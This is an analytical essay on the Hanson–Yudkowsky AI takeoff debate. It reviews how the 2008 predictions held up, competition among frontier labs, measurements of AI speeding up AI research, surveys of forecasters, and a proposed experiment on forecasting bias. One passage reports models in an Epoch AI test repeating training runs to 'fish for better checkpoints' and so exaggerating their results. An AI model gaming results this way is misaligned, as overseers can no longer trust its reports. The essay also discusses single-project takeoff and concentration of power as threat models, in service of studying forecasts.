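The eighteen years since Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate offer more direct evidence about how advanced AI might develop than earlier history does, because both made claims about the period before takeoff that can now be checked against events. Those events do not settle the dispute, since takeoff has at most just begun.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

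The 2023 scorecard *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* covers claims from the collected debate that later events had tested. It assesses each claim by whether those events would have surprised a believer in Yudkowsky's views more than a believer in Hanson's.

| Yudkowsky's claim, which Hanson doubted | Who did better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, was a dead end | Yudkowsky | Language models do far more without it |
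| AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI is much closer, but both had given very wide ranges of dates |
| AIs would struggle to exchange what they had learned | Hanson | Engineers often reuse one network's learning in another |
| Improvements to one AI project would seldom help others | Hanson | Most projects now use similar designs |
| Algorithms would matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress after 2012 depended on far more computing power |
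| AI would need little of what humans had already learned | Undecided | AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games, but language models train on human writing |
| A few deep insights would be enough | Hard to call, leaning to Hanson | Progress has come mostly from many small improvements |

The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

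Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. One reader of the scorecard estimated that algorithms became about 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in a single training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Another reader thought this understated the importance of ideas, because researchers in 2008 would have got further with modern algorithms than with modern chips. Even so, the "brain in a box in a basement" of the original debate looks much less likely when the leading projects fill buildings with chips. Buying or building more hardware also takes time and is hard to hide.

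The scorecard depends on its author's judgment. The author chose which claims to include, skimmed parts of the debate that seemed irrelevant, and interpreted what each debater meant. Readers disagreed most about whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. One would have given that point to Yudkowsky, because companies usually train each new language model from scratch, and averaging two networks works only if they shared their early training. Another objected that when Yudkowsky said improvements would not spread, he meant what an AI learns about solving problems, not the general design its builders chose.

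The clear calls also leave out Hanson's worst mistake, his belief that AI would need separate engineering for a great many skills. His admiration for Cyc reflected that belief, yet one language model can write programs, essays and proofs. The author excluded the mistake because Yudkowsky had not plainly predicted such a general model either. A reader who scored the debate differently gave Yudkowsky the advantage on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and Hanson the advantage on computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell their output to the world.

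That split fits the suspicion that forecasters overrate single winners and underrate the pace of change, but two people are too few to reveal a bias. Yudkowsky expected too much from a small group with a deep insight, and Hanson greatly overestimated how long general AI would take. Both errors can be explained without bias. In 2008, for example, nobody had yet seen what a very large neural network could do.

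### How close the leading companies are

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were close enough for a single release to change their order. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis put a new Google model at the top of its overall index. Three weeks later, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) ranked another new Google model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models also lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. When Epoch AI tried both on its own work, neither met its standard for employees.

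A few very large companies are competing at the front, and many others follow them. This matches neither the lone project that Yudkowsky imagined nor Hanson's broad economy of AI producers. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models.

Various kinds of leaks help developers that are behind. One is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, as Chinese companies have done with American models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers this the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A rival can learn from a model this way without access to its internals, which is closer to Hanson's expectations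 than to Yudkowsky's.

Computing power is much less evenly spread than ability. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

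A fourteenfold difference between two sites suggests that China's models are closer to the front than its hardware is, although it does not measure the difference between the two countries. Shared ideas can explain that while people do most of the research, but automated research would favour the country with more chips, as Parrack argued. None of the three leading American companies has such an obvious handicap. Owning the largest site does not guarantee the best model either, since SpaceX, which owns it, made none of the top three models in the November ranking.

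### When two laboratories make the same discovery

OpenAI and Anthropic made the same discovery at about the same time in October 2026. This is a stricter test of how close two laboratories are than rankings, which compare models on well-known benchmarks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to find yes-or-no choices that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the choices. According to the hypothesis, the work grows exponentially with the number of choices, whatever the method. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a separate refutation, the core of which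 an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input.

Anthropic's model had therefore produced the central idea ten days before OpenAI published its proof, so it cannot have copied that proof. Pure coincidence is also unlikely. If each company had been equally likely to succeed at any time in a two-year period, independently of the other, the chance of their finishing within a month of each other would have been about 8 percent.

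Shared causes make the coincidence less surprising. Both companies train similar kinds of model on much the same published mathematics. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between companies. Both companies had also begun using their strongest models on famous open problems. Outsiders cannot rule out that a rumour helped too, because a company that hears a rival is close to a proof has reason to devote a month of computing time to the problem.

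The result is relevant to locus under any of these explanations, because a leader loses its advantage when a rival catches up, whether through independent effort or gossip. But the explanation matters for what will happen next. If the companies are close because they draw on the same papers and pool of staff, the gap between them could widen once each relies on secret work by its own AI. If they are close because they have similar amounts of computing power and use it in similar ways, secrecy alone will not widen the gap.

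A second pair of discoveries had more obvious strategic value. On December 5, 2026, the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Stories of a local takeoff usually include powers such as secretly reading other people's messages or breaking into their systems. Here, two companies found such weaknesses, and both told the American government before they told the public. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

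The statement is good evidence that both companies had this kind of ability. But they have not named the algorithms or released their methods. They may have found different weaknesses, and one may have been months ahead of the other.

Two matched discoveries are also weak evidence of how often such matches occur. Like the old lists of multiple discoveries, they leave out discoveries that only one party made. OpenAI released a batch of other mathematical results on October 6, and a fairer test would count how many of them a rival's model could also find within a month. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was especially likely to produce a match because it was famous, precisely stated and easy to check once solved, while a company looking for a better way to train models has no such clear target.

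### How much AI is speeding up AI research

How close rivals are to each other is evidence about where advanced AI will take off. The most relevant evidence about speed is how much AI already contributes to building its successors. The main measurements all point to a rapid rise in that contribution, but they measure different things.

| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finish unaided | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October |
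| OpenAI: delegated tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Anthropic: share of its AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |
| METR: pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | 1.9 since October 2025 |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over. For its figure, Anthropic counted a task as led by Claude if Claude completed most of it from a broad request while a person supervised, and it relied partly on Claude to do the rating.

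Performance also varies greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

A success rate of 46 percent is impressive for a single task but leaves people with a lot to do in a whole project. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, and a failure at any of them ruins it, agents working alone would complete about 2 percent of projects, assuming the tasks are independent. At a success rate of 90 percent, they would complete 59 percent. Steady improvement on single tasks could therefore produce a fairly sudden change in how much research AI can do without help.

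Measures of activity look even more dramatic, but they are weaker evidence of faster progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June they had worked less time than people. But high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the work that AI does worst takes up a growing share of researchers' time and experiments still need computing power.

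The METR researcher Thomas Kwa has used this kind of reasoning to question how much faster Anthropic's research has become. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding would at most double what the researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress itself by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR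 would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The estimate depends heavily on how the index is analysed. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for that lower figure besides Anthropic pulling away from the others. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also could not observe the same company without AI, so this was not an experiment.

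Forecasters have read the result as a sign that events are moving quickly. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought METR's finding put reality several months ahead of that scenario. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

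An intelligence explosion, however, would require the speedup to keep growing rather than stay at a factor of 2, and one estimate from one company can't show whether it will.

Google DeepMind has given two quite different accounts of AI's role in its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment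 for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be accurate if Kavukcuoglu meant newer models, or was using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any help AI gives its developers. The October account deserves more weight because it included measurements.

The best evidence against rapid automation comes from attempts to make AI do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models had to invent a training method without looking anything up. The aim was to match the gains from a recent human method that the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older ideas. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

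Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People then had to check everything, which offsets some of the time AI saves. Two newer models still failed to match the human method, though they had probably seen it during training, so both thinking of an idea and carrying it out were difficult.

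In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a separate group of researchers who found the same mixture of skill and weakness. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its answers. The agent solved the engineering problems, but both authors rejected its work because it contributed nothing new. It had settled on a few approaches early and struggled to abandon the bad ones. By contrast, on a programming test with a clear goal, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 on a task that would probably take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

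These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. AI can double the pace of research by doing the engineering while people choose the ideas, but the choice of ideas then limits further gains. Epoch AI tested only one invention, and two months later better models were available than the newest ones in its test. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast". OpenAI's staff also report a change within a single generation of models. According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

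Epoch AI's test also bears on locus. AI systems at two companies had refuted a famous hypothesis, but systems of the same generation could not reinvent one unfamiliar training method. If this is typical, a company might keep a method secret for longer than the matched mathematical discoveries suggest, at least until its rivals' human researchers thought of it.

### Whether the leaders will stay close

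Hanson's picture has held up well while people have done most of the research, and it continued to hold through the first stage of automation. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter between February and August, but Google still took first place in October. All three leading companies were automating their research at once, so they could all speed up without the gaps between them widening.

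But a quarter of the work is well short of the crossover, where an AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected the advantage to appear near or after that point. Someone who believes in a local takeoff might therefore also have predicted a close race before the crossover, so the close race is only weak evidence against a local takeoff. It is stronger evidence against versions in which an unknown team overtakes everybody, because such a team would now have to beat several companies that already use AI to do research.

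By Kokotajlo's reasoning, doubling the pace doubles the value of any lead measured in months. Companies can also lose time quickly. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer after a security incident, and a few weeks can be enough to change the order of the leading companies. Staff from all the major Western laboratories have since asked the American government to support ways for all frontier developers to slow down together. They explain in their statement, which Clark reproduces, that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

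Secrecy is also growing, which helps a leader keep its gains. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it was taking out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The same secrecy makes the gap between companies hard to measure. Public rankings cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9. A company's private lead could likewise be larger than its public scores suggest.

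The matched discoveries came from internal models, which suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models were also close in ability, at least in mathematics. The discoveries are not evidence about Google's unreleased models, or about who was ahead in AI research, the ability that matters most for a takeoff. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this ability is becoming harder to measure.

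## Testing the biases on forecasters

No published study appears to have tested Vinding's suspicions on actual forecasts of takeoff by checking whether the people with the strongest biases also give the highest odds to a fast local takeoff. Psychologists have measured how people explain murders, credit leaders and extend curves. Other researchers have surveyed AI experts, but mostly about how fast machines might improve, while Vinding's suspicions mainly concern where takeoff would happen.

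### Surveys of takeoff expectations

Experts have answered questions about takeoff speed since 2012, and the typical answer has hardly changed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent, according to Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering.

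AI Impacts put similar questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people, about 300 of whom answered each question on takeoff. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of first outperforming them, and 60 percent within 30 years. The median chance of explosive technological progress within two years was 20 percent.

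Other participants read an argument that once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Their median estimate of the chance that the argument was broadly correct was 41 to 60 percent. All these medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, except the median of 60 percent, which was 50 percent in 2016.

Forecasters can disagree widely even when their median answer stays steady. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the middle half of the 2016 answers to the 10 percent question ranged from 1 to 25 percent.

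The steadiness of researchers' takeoff forecasts is still surprising, because they changed their minds about other things. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their views on takeoff may rest on something other than AI progress. The releases also gave them less reason to change those views, since a better chatbot is evidence that human-level AI will arrive sooner, but not much evidence about what will happen afterwards. Since then, METR and others have measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which bears directly on takeoff. If researchers gave the same answers today, it would be much harder to believe that evidence had shaped their views.

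None of these questions was about whether one project would win. Grace and colleagues also did not compare takeoff answers by region, which would have been a rough test of individualism bias. They did compare regions on other questions. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people 11 years earlier than other researchers did, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 10 percent, against 5 percent for those from Europe or North America. If individualism made people fear AI, Western researchers should have given the higher estimate. But someone can expect extinction without expecting one project to win, and "Asia" covers many different cultures.

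Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, came closer to asking where advanced AI will take off. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it for themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Concentration of power was among the most common concerns.

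The researchers mostly gave practical reasons. Twelve mentioned the advantage of keeping such a model from competitors, and ten mentioned the pressure to earn money by selling it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the same considerations. But people can think of good reasons for a view they already hold by intuition, so interviews can't show whether the reasons or the intuition came first.

### Do forecasts respond to evidence or to wording?

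A forecast that rests on arguments should change when the technical evidence changes, but not when the same evidence is reworded. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) tested something close to the first condition. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had passed various tests.

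| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

One piece of hypothetical evidence removed most of the disagreement. Participants also distinguished between kinds of evidence, since neither group thought success at day-long research tasks would be very informative. The experts' forecasts in the table barely changed, but they put the chance above half if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

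Agreement about speed did not lead to agreement about its effects. The participants also forecast extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5 percent for every event and the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up. Technical evidence may therefore settle arguments about laboratories more easily than arguments about effects on the world outside them. The pilot can't establish this, because it had only 18 participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

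Forecasters also respond to real events. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how AI would rank among history's technologies by 2040. The scale runs to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Much of the movement was probably noise, because 15 percent of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than a point while 11 percent lowered theirs by as much after the same nine months of news.

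The same panel forecast when AI would beat strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it does so this century. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are about when takeoff might begin, not how fast or where it would happen.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year when machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people, and others for the probability that they would do so by certain years. The answers implied a wait of 17 years with one wording and 34 with the other. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

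Expert forecasts therefore don't rest on argument alone, though these effects don't favour a single winner. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) go further, arguing that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on metaphors and views of history than on technical knowledge. They base this on an analysis of what the two camps have written. The METR pilot supports their claim for disputes about AI's effects, but not for disputes about the pace of research.

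In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson suggested asking people who worry about AI what percentage of those who agree with them do so for the same reasons. If a hundred forecasters expect a local takeoff and each relies on a different premise, something other than the premises may be producing the agreement. Disagreement alone is less useful for detecting a bias. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, but a bias that all the experts shared would not show up in those differences.

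### Who becomes a forecaster

In 2014 Tomasik plotted the views of people in the takeoff debate against their years of experience in commercial software. The chart eventually covered 23 people. Those with little experience, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, tended to expect a "hard" takeoff, while several with about 30 years expected a "soft" one. Perhaps people who build large systems learn that progress takes thousands of small fixes, as Hanson thinks. Or perhaps, as the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Tomasik, being too close to something keeps people from seeing the big picture.

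The chart isn't enough to decide between them. Tomasik put it together in a few hours from people whose views he happened to know, and warned readers not to trust it much. He placed Elon Musk at the hard end partly because Musk expected human-level AI soon, which is a forecast of when takeoff begins. His "hard" takeoff also combined speed with a lack of time for competition. The people who expected a hard takeoff were generally younger, so age could explain the pattern as well as experience does.

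A more general problem is that people choose whether to join this debate. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for a local takeoff and 100 find it convincing. If 30 percent of those believers and 2 percent of the others go on to work on AI risk, the field gains 30 believers and 18 doubters. Believers make up 63 percent of the recruits, compared with 10 percent of the students, even though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who treated the recruits' views as 48 independent judgments would greatly overestimate how convincing readers find the case.

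Some real groups differ by about as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in the 40 to 60 percent range before hearing the speakers. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5 percent. The wording and dates differed, but people who attend an evening on AI risk are clearly not typical. Similarly, the volunteers in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for machines that are better than people at every cognitive task. Their combined forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 were about right, so selection did not make them bad forecasters.

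Doubters may also include many people who have never weighed the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

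AI companies also select their staff, and then show them things that outsiders don't see. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with American adults in August 2026. It found that 91 percent of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the samples included 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. According to the summary, the researchers also put people's answers into an economic model, which implied that the American economy would grow in 2030 by 17.1 percent based on the median employee's answers and 5.4 percent based on the median adult's.

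Employees might expect more because optimists apply to work at Anthropic, because they own shares in it, or because AI already helps them more. There is some evidence that AI helps them more. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of the employees said a task suited to AI took a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26 percent of the public. Both groups also saw much the same connection between AI doing their own work and higher unemployment, so they seem to reason alike from different experiences. Sacher and colleagues did not ask whether Anthropic or anyone else would leave its competitors behind.

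Selection could also make a bias common among forecasters even if it is rare in the population. For example, a few people may have an unusually strong sense that somebody is about to seize power, and that sense may draw them to the subject. Researchers who tested only the public would miss this. To measure selection, they could record students' views before the students encounter the arguments and see who later enters the field. They could also pay randomly chosen people to study the arguments for several weeks. If those people made much the same forecasts as people who chose the field, selection would explain little.

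### What each explanation predicts

The suspected biases make different predictions, and so does the view that forecasters are mostly following arguments.

| Source of the forecast | Differences between cultures | What should raise the odds of a single winner |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved alertness to upstarts | Present everywhere | Cues of dominance, such as a commanding tone |
| Individualism bias | Stronger in individualist cultures | A named inventor or leader at the centre of events |
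| Arguments about mechanisms | Small, if people have the same information | Evidence that a leader can keep its discoveries secret |

A forecast based on arguments should not change because of a commanding tone or a famous founder, unless these reveal something about what the AI can do. A cue can easily do so. For example, an AI that hides its plans is showing dominance, but it is also harder to stop, so a careful forecaster should give it better odds. An experimenter would need to vary a cue that carries almost no information, such as whether the same status report is written in a boastful or a modest style.

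The cultural predictions need care too. A difference between countries would not rule out an instinct, because evolved tendencies can vary with circumstances, as the settled and nomadic !Kung show. A similar result everywhere would not prove an instinct either, because people all over the world watch the same films about rebellious machines. If Japanese people tend to credit organisations, naming a company might affect their forecasts as much as naming its founder affects American ones.

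### An experiment with two descriptions of one scenario

Researchers could test these predictions by giving people the same facts in different words. Each participant would read one of these two passages, chosen at random:

- "Orion is an AI that runs as 10,000 copies and does most of the research at one company. It has made research there five times faster. It uses each discovery to improve itself. Three rival companies are four months behind."
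- "At one company, 10,000 copies of a program do most of the research, which now goes five times faster. Each discovery spreads from copy to copy and improves them all. Three rival companies are four months behind."

The passages contain the same number of copies, the same speed-up and the same rivals, but one describes an agent's rise and the other a network's growth. Participants would then answer separate questions about speed and locus, in random order. For speed, they would estimate how many months it will take for AI to do every job better than any person. For locus, they would estimate the probability that in five years one company, or its AI, will control more than half of the world's computing power. They would also say how much governments should spend on preventing this, to help separate their caution from their beliefs.

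To compare the effect of wording with the effect of evidence, the researchers would also tell half of each group that rivals usually copy a discovery within two weeks, and the other half that copying usually takes a year. Anyone following the arguments should think a single winner is much more likely if copying takes a year. The same people can serve in both comparisons, so this requires no extra participants.

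The experiment could also test exponential growth bias by giving half of the participants the AI's growth as a doubling time and the other half the same growth as a monthly percentage. The choice of format should affect forecasts of how fast AI will take off far more than forecasts of where it will.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let *d* be the difference between the groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

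*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

For a *d* of 0.2, this comes to about 392 people per group, or 784 in all. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, answers to the two-year question had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If answers about a single winner varied as much, the experiment could detect a shift of about 5 points, for example from 19 to 24 percent.

A test of individualism bias needs more people because it compares two differences. Researchers would have to measure the effect of wording in both the United States and Japan, then subtract one from the other. Four averages contribute random error instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a cultural difference of 0.2 takes about 784 people in each of the four cells, or more than 3,100 in total. If the true difference were 0.1, the test would need four times as many.

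Recruiting that many members of the public is easy, but there are few professional forecasters of AI. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's question would make two groups of 132, enough to detect a shift of about 8 points but not 5. There are more AI researchers, but at the 2023 survey's response rate of about 15 percent, recruiting 784 of them would take around 5,200 invitations.

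| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent passage raises the odds of a single winner equally in both countries, and a boastful style raises them further | Alertness to upstarts, or films seen in both countries |
| It raises them much more in the United States | Individualism bias |
| It shortens forecasts of takeoff as much as it raises the odds of a single winner | Orion simply seems more capable |
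| It raises spending on prevention but not the odds | Caution instead of a biased belief |
| It affects the public but not forecasters | A bias that study or experience removes |
| It has almost no effect, while the time rivals need to copy has a large one | Forecasts that rest mainly on arguments |

Several things other than the biases could produce the same results. Readers of the network passage might assume that discoveries also spread to rivals, so the researchers should ask them afterwards how far behind they thought the rivals were and how easily the rivals could copy the discoveries. A translator might make Orion sound more human in Japanese than in English. People in some countries avoid extreme answers, which would shrink any effect there and could look like a cultural difference in bias. Professional forecasters might recognise the experiment's purpose from the wording.

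If the passages did produce different forecasts, at least one group would be wrong, but the researchers would not know which. The agent passage might make people overestimate the chance of a single winner, or the network passage might make them forget that one company owns all 10,000 copies. Another group could read the facts as a list of numbers, to help show which passage had changed people's forecasts. If the forecasts did not differ, participants might still be picturing a single agent whichever version they read. To check, the researchers could ask participants to retell the scenario in their own words, then count how many readers of the network passage described the program as wanting or planning something.
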